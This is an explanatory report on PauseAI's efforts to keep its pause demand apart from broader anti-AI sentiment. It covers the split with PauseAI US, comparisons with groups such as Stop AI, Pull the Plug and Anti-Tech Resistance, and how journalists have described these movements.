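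Attitudes to technology played almost no part in the split. Elmore told Shapira that if people stopped the train, they might one day restart it and "go somewhere cool". She did criticize the technical safety community, though not PauseAI, for a love of technology that she thought had held back the early alignment researchers. She said they saw themselves as futurists and could not stand being called Luddites, and she thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had taken longer than necessary to accept that AI needed a treaty.

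### What happened to the name

Yudkowsky wrote that PauseAI had legitimate reasons to cut ties with PauseAI US, and that in its position he would be "frantic" to do so and would probably change his own organisation's name. When a critic asked whether he accepted the argument about character and nonviolence, he replied that he was not endorsing all of PauseAI's reasoning. Elmore had publicly criticised him too, so he was not neutral.

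Another reader objected that giving up the name would reward the group whose behaviour PauseAI had condemned, but acknowledged that PauseAI could change only its own name, not that of Elmore's group. A new name would end the confusion, but PauseAI would lose much of the recognition it had built since 2023. Its British and French chapters were still campaigning as PauseAI in November 2026.

Fournes withdrew support only from the leaders of PauseAI US, and said he looked forward to working with supporters in the United States. But those supporters now had to choose between the organisation that ran campaigns in their country and the international one that had disowned its leaders.

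## Has PauseAI kept apart from the general opposition to AI?

PauseAI has kept its demand largely separate from the wider anger about AI, but has had less success separating its image. In mid-2026 its leaders wrote that it should avoid any association with "general anti-AI sentiment". A few months earlier it had marched with critics of present-day AI, and it still counted that march among its achievements. PauseAI had no announced part in protests that other coalitions held later that year. Journalists nevertheless often describe it as one of several "anti-AI" groups.

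### The fear of looking like Luddites

In their funding appeal, da Rui and Fournes list "Luddite-coding" as one of five ways PauseAI could fail. By this they mean that the public comes to see the group as hostile to technology and progress rather than as a safety campaign. The warning signs they watch for are news coverage that presents PauseAI as Luddites and supporters who describe themselves in anti-technology terms. Their remedy is to keep to a positive demand and practise "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment". They think PauseAI could recover from a Luddite image, but only slowly.

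The image matters to them partly because of how people join movements. They cite the sociologists Doug McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen, who studied when a friend's involvement persuades someone to take part. It tends to do so when joining fits how the person already sees themselves. A lawyer can join a group of sensible people who take experts' warnings seriously and still feel like a lawyer, but may stay away if colleagues would think the group was full of cranks.

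The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that they did not oppose technology. He said they objected to employers disrupting their lives by bringing in machines without limits, and turned to violence after nobody listened. If he is right, the illustrators and trade unionists whom PauseAI welcomes have much in common with the Luddites. PauseAI is worried about the caricature of Luddites as opponents of technology, because that is what most newspaper readers have in mind.

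PauseAI accepts anyone who wants a pause, including people who are angry about AI, so its rule of "non-association" applies mainly to what it says and whom it works with. Da Rui and Fournes want to recruit such people. They expect public concern to keep rising whatever PauseAI does, and warn that without an organised movement this concern will find "more hostile outlets" and make AI safety look "socially radioactive". They hope to gather it into a movement about catastrophic risk.

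### Moyer's four roles

To explain where PauseAI stands, da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American strategist of social movements. Moyer thought that a lasting movement needs people in four roles, and that it tends to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes apply the roles to AI as follows:

- **Citizens** understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. This role includes scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and people who explain AI to the public.
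- **Reformers** work inside institutions, where they brief politicians and draft policy. The examples are ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- **Change agents** organise citizens, build coalitions and win over the majority.
- **Rebels** force the issue onto the public agenda through opposition and defiance.

Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI as a change agent. They admit that most readers would probably take it for a rebel because it holds protests, but they say a rebel protests to defy the authorities, whereas PauseAI protests to show politicians how many voters care about AI and how serious they are. This fits its practice of obeying the law and cooperating with the police.

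The scheme becomes less clear when da Rui and Fournes describe the rebels in AI as groups "building on general anti-AI sentiment". Moyer's roles, as they present them, depend on what people do, but this description picks out different groups because it depends on what people feel. Pull the Plug draws on broad discontent with AI, but it holds legal marches and asks the government to pay for citizens' assemblies, which don't seem to fit the rebel role. PauseAI's own campaign about jobs draws on some of the same discontent.

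Da Rui and Fournes have a practical reason for drawing the line so strictly. They say parts of the AI industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents. If PauseAI looked like a rebel group, the industry could discredit it in the same way, and ordinary people might become more reluctant to admit they were worried. The two also dislike what they call the "inflammatory and occasionally violence-infused ethos of the anti-AI space".

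But they do not want the rebels to disappear. They think all four roles strengthen one another and that the groups filling them should ideally coordinate. PauseAI would find it difficult to coordinate with groups whose reputation it is trying not to share. It could benefit from the attention rebels attract without meeting them, but then it could not ask them to tone down a slogan or postpone a blockade.

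### Why Pull the Plug was an acceptable partner

Da Rui and Fournes openly acknowledge the February march with Pull the Plug, and mention in the same appeal that the partners focused on present-day harms. They also write that chapters had planned most of early 2026's public events before the new leadership reorganised PauseAI. This is the only hint that policy may have changed after the march. Da Rui became deputy director of the British chapter, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, which calls the march "a great success of coalition building".

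A better explanation is that PauseAI's leaders distinguish between criticising AI's harms and opposing AI altogether. Pull the Plug says it isn't anti-AI. In PauseAI's press release about the march, a Pull the Plug spokesperson acknowledged that AI sometimes takes care of boring tasks, but objected that politicians were giving it power over people's lives without asking them. PauseAI also wants democratic control of AI, so it could work with Pull the Plug without opposing the technology in general.

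Pull the Plug's technical lead says on its team page that he built the group's website without using AI, while PauseAI's volunteers use AI to improve theirs. A visitor could reasonably conclude that people at Pull the Plug like AI less than the group's official position implies.

PauseAI UK also presents itself as a movement about human-level and superhuman AI "rather than the current harms of AI", and it regards its name as a safeguard against confusion because the name contains its main demand. Its sign-up page called the February march an "AI Safety March", while Extinction Rebellion called it the March Against the Machines. Extinction Rebellion's title includes no demand and presents machines as the enemy, so people who heard only that title could easily have mistaken the march for a protest against technology.

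### Other groups that want to stop or slow AI

The groups in this table differ more in their demands and methods than the label "anti-AI" suggests.

| Group | Demand | Main methods | Attitude to technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty halting frontier AI until it is safe and under democratic control | Legal protests and lobbying | Says it is not against technology |
| Stop the AI Race | A promise by each company to pause if all the others do | Marches | Objects to the race for more powerful models |
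| Freeze AI walkout | A halt while the public and Congress set rules | Walkouts, rallies and a petition | Blames AI companies for a wide range of harms |
| Pull the Plug | Regulation and binding citizens' assemblies | Marches and local groups | Says it is not against technology or AI |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Blockades and other protests | Objects to one kind of AI |
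| Anti-Tech Resistance | An end to industrial technology | Blockades and disruption of events | Opposes modern technology as such |

Stop AI, a Californian group, differs from PauseAI most clearly in method. Its members have been arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and in November 2025 the San Francisco public defender's office served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage in connection with a trial of Stop AI members. Stop AI wants to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most things people can. PauseAI's demand is milder in principle, because a pause can end, but if nobody ever solved alignment, both groups would want the same systems banned indefinitely.

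Stop AI has also had to separate itself from violence. It says it removed both of its founders in 2025. One of them, Sam Kirchner, disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader, and Stop AI alerted OpenAI and the police because it feared he might attack the company. No attack followed. The group still says it is committed to nonviolence but, unlike PauseAI, it interprets that commitment as allowing people to break the law.

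Stop the AI Race is much closer to PauseAI. It asks the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major company credibly does so. PauseAI had made nearly the same demand at the February march, though its version also covered countries.

The same people and groups attend one another's events, which makes their differences harder for outsiders to see. One of Stop AI's leaders told Goldman that the group had joined a Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026. In October, Stop the AI Race was a partner in the National Walkout to Freeze AI, a much broader protest.

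### A coalition that asked for a freeze

The walkout on 20 October 2026 came closer than any other event that year to uniting the American opposition to AI. Activists held rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions had launched the organiser, Irreplaceable, only that August, to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and press for federal laws.

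Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names 18 partner organisations. They include the union National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the list.

This coalition asked for a halt to AI development, and its web page prominently featured extinction, though Da Rui and Fournes might well have regarded the coalition as an example of general anti-AI sentiment. The page quoted Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose warning had made headlines in September, and Leo Gao of OpenAI, who thought AI might kill everyone. It turned to other complaints only after these quotations, accusing companies of stealing work, destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities.

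PauseAI's jobs campaign uses the opposite order, starting with work and ending with extinction. PauseAI fears that allies with other worries will draw a movement away from catastrophic risk, but here a coalition of unions, climate groups and women's groups itself adopted the extinction warning. It did so a few weeks after employees of AI companies had put extinction in the headlines, so it might not have opened with that warning a year earlier, and it might drop it when the news changes.

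Irreplaceable took its inspiration from the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons, which brought a million people to Central Park in New York in 1982. That campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together. KQED described the 2026 demand as a pause to give the public and Congress time to write rules, and did not mention a treaty. If the United States paused alone, that would be the unilateral pause PauseAI says it does not want.

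PauseAI may have had other reasons to stay out. It does not run campaigns in the United States, and some of the partners take positions that would be awkward for a group that insists on political neutrality. One partner is called Schools Drop ICE, a reference to the American immigration enforcement agency. Nobody has said whether Irreplaceable invited PauseAI or PauseAI US, so their absence is weak evidence that either deliberately stayed out.

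### A movement that does oppose technology

Anti-Tech Resistance, founded in France in 2022, fits the popular idea of a Luddite much better than any of the others. It wants to destroy the industrial system and return to pre-industrial technology. It takes much of its thinking from Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs.

It has protested against AI as one part of a system that it rejects entirely. In November 2024 its members blockaded a cybersecurity conference in Rennes over the use of AI for military and civilian purposes. Three months later they disrupted a meeting of AI critics in Paris, objecting that its organisers had invited the city's mayor, Anne Hidalgo, whom they accused of supporting AI.

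PauseAI would gain little from an alliance with Anti-Tech Resistance, even if it did not care about its image. Anti-Tech Resistance thinks nobody can reform the technological system, so it has no reason to campaign for a treaty that leaves most of that system in place. Some people might confuse it with PauseAI's French chapter, since both work in France and avoid party politics, but their aims are very different.

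Other campaigners keep away from Anti-Tech Resistance too. In June 2025, Extinction Rebellion joined several French left-wing and environmental groups in a statement that called Anti-Tech Resistance reactionary. Extinction Rebellion marches against AI companies, but it evidently also distinguishes opposing those companies from opposing modern technology.

### Separate protests in November and December

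PauseAI held what it called its largest rally so far on 21 November 2026. Mills reports that about 1,000 people came and demanded a moratorium on advanced AI until verifiable safety measures and democratic controls were in place, which are essentially PauseAI's usual conditions. Mills mentions the rally only briefly, in an article about a later march in London, and does not name a venue or any partners, so it is unclear whether PauseAI organised it alone. It is also unclear who counted the crowd.

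If the figure is roughly right, PauseAI had become much less dependent on allies for turnout. After the February march of about 300 people, the British chapter aimed to hold a protest at least twice as large. Its estimate that attendance doubles every seven months implied about 700 people by late November. The warnings from AI company employees in September brought a surge of recruits, which probably explains more of the increase than any change in PauseAI's alliances.

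Two weeks later, on 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led their own March Against the Machines from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills named the two groups as the organisers and put the turnout in the hundreds. Kumar (2026) also named them as participants in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a Telugu news report from India. The headline means roughly "People take to the streets to say no to AI", but Pull the Plug does not describe its own position that way.

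PauseAI's supporters were free to attend, because Pull the Plug's home page, *Let People Control AI*, invited "any and all organisations and individuals" concerned about the effects of AI. But there is no evidence that PauseAI took part officially. Mills mentions PauseAI only in connection with its own rally, and Pull the Plug did not name it in the invitation.

The December march also fit PauseAI's aims less well than the February one. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug complained about misinformation, surveillance, copied work and environmental damage. It said these harms fell hardest on women, racialised people and trans people, and asked for regulation and democratic oversight. The group did not mention a pause or the danger of losing control of AI there, although its home page had warned about rogue AI at the time of the February march.

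The sign-up form let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student section of the march. It listed no section for people worried about extinction, who would have had to tick "other". After the march, Pull the Plug held an assembly to discuss the results of what it called Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. The group had evidently developed its own programme in the nine months since it marched with PauseAI.

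PauseAI may have stayed away to avoid this broader programme, or the two groups may have planned their events separately. There is no sign of a quarrel like the one with PauseAI US.

### What journalists call PauseAI

The hardest test of PauseAI's image came in April 2026, after the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home. Goldman covered PauseAI and Stop AI together and called both "anti-AI groups", partly because their names are similar and partly because the man accused of the attack had used PauseAI's Discord server and joined Stop AI's public forum. He asked on the Stop AI forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

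Goldman's article explained the differences, but its headline didn't mention them. The article described the dispute over law-breaking between Elmore and Stop AI's founders, and it quoted Lubrano, who saw a clear distinction between violent enemies of technology and people who want regulation or a pause. Elmore predicted that as people learned more about AI, they would find it harder to paint all its critics "with one brush".

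Some later coverage supports her prediction. When PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street in September 2026, IBTimes UK described the participants as "AI protesters" who wanted stronger safeguards for advanced AI. Foot wrote that the group wanted the government to stop companies developing the next generation of AI. That is a fair summary of its policy, but it leaves out the treaty. Neither report portrayed the protesters as disliking technology.

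By contrast, journalists who covered the joint march in February wrote of an "anti-AI" or "anti-robot" movement. PauseAI may be described more accurately when it protests under its own name with its own demand. But this comparison rests on a handful of articles by very different writers, and one of the writers on the joint march was openly hostile. The September protest also took place when extinction was already in the news, so journalists had less need to explain why anyone would want to stop AI.

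Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, published that October, shows both tendencies. It groups PauseAI with artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren, and opens with a photograph of a placard that reads "Water for Humans NOT AI!" But the first person it introduces is Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer whom the writer, Ginnia Cheng, calls "no technophobe". Rehman had begun studying biology alongside astrophysics because she wanted to extend human life, but she has put her degree on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years.

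Da Rui and Fournes's second warning sign is supporters who describe themselves as opponents of technology. Rehman's story would reassure them about this. David Gould's account is less reassuring, because he had the impression that about half of his Australian recruits cared more about other grievances than about extinction. Journalists can choose which of these members to interview, and PauseAI can influence that choice only by deciding whom to put forward.

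Apart from any association with Luddites, PauseAI's name may also hurt its reputation. A reader of da Rui and Fournes's appeal from the French AI safety centre CeSIA pointed to survey evidence that people want to slow or pause AI, and asked why the pair seemed reluctant to associate themselves with PauseAI. The reader suggested that an organisation might do better without its ultimate demand in its name. PauseAI UK values the name because it states that demand. A less explicit name might attract more prominent supporters, but journalists and allies could more easily mistake the group for a general protest against AI.

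### One marcher's reason for joining

The novelist Robin Sloan, who had spent ten years thinking about language models, joined the Stop the AI Race march through San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters on 11 July 2026. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he would not have joined a march about "the diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". He joined this one because it had a specific goal that companies could conceivably meet.

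Sloan did not want to outlaw language models. He thought businesses and researchers could spend decades learning to use the existing ones, so a pause would leave them plenty to do. He also supported a pause even if AI proved less dangerous than the most worried people feared. PauseAI's big-tent approach depends on people like him, who support a pause without sharing the leaders' view of extinction, and a reputation for disliking technology could drive them away.

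He had some evidence that the demand was realistic. He had marched to Anthropic's headquarters, and he quoted the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company, as expecting Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If the marchers had been angry but made no specific request, the company would have had nothing to agree to.

Sloan estimated the crowd at the July march in the low hundreds, while about two dozen people came to the Freeze AI rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in October. This difference is weak evidence that a precise demand draws more people than a broad one, because the march was on a sunny Saturday, whereas the rally was part of a Tuesday walkout that spread its supporters over 50 cities.

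Stop the AI Race took part in both. One of its organisers, Max Blair, spoke at the October rally, where some of the placards read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The group kept its own demand and was able to address people who would probably never have come to a march about frontier models. PauseAI could also send speakers to other groups' events without changing its demand, though its leaders would have to accept sometimes being photographed beside placards they disagreed with.
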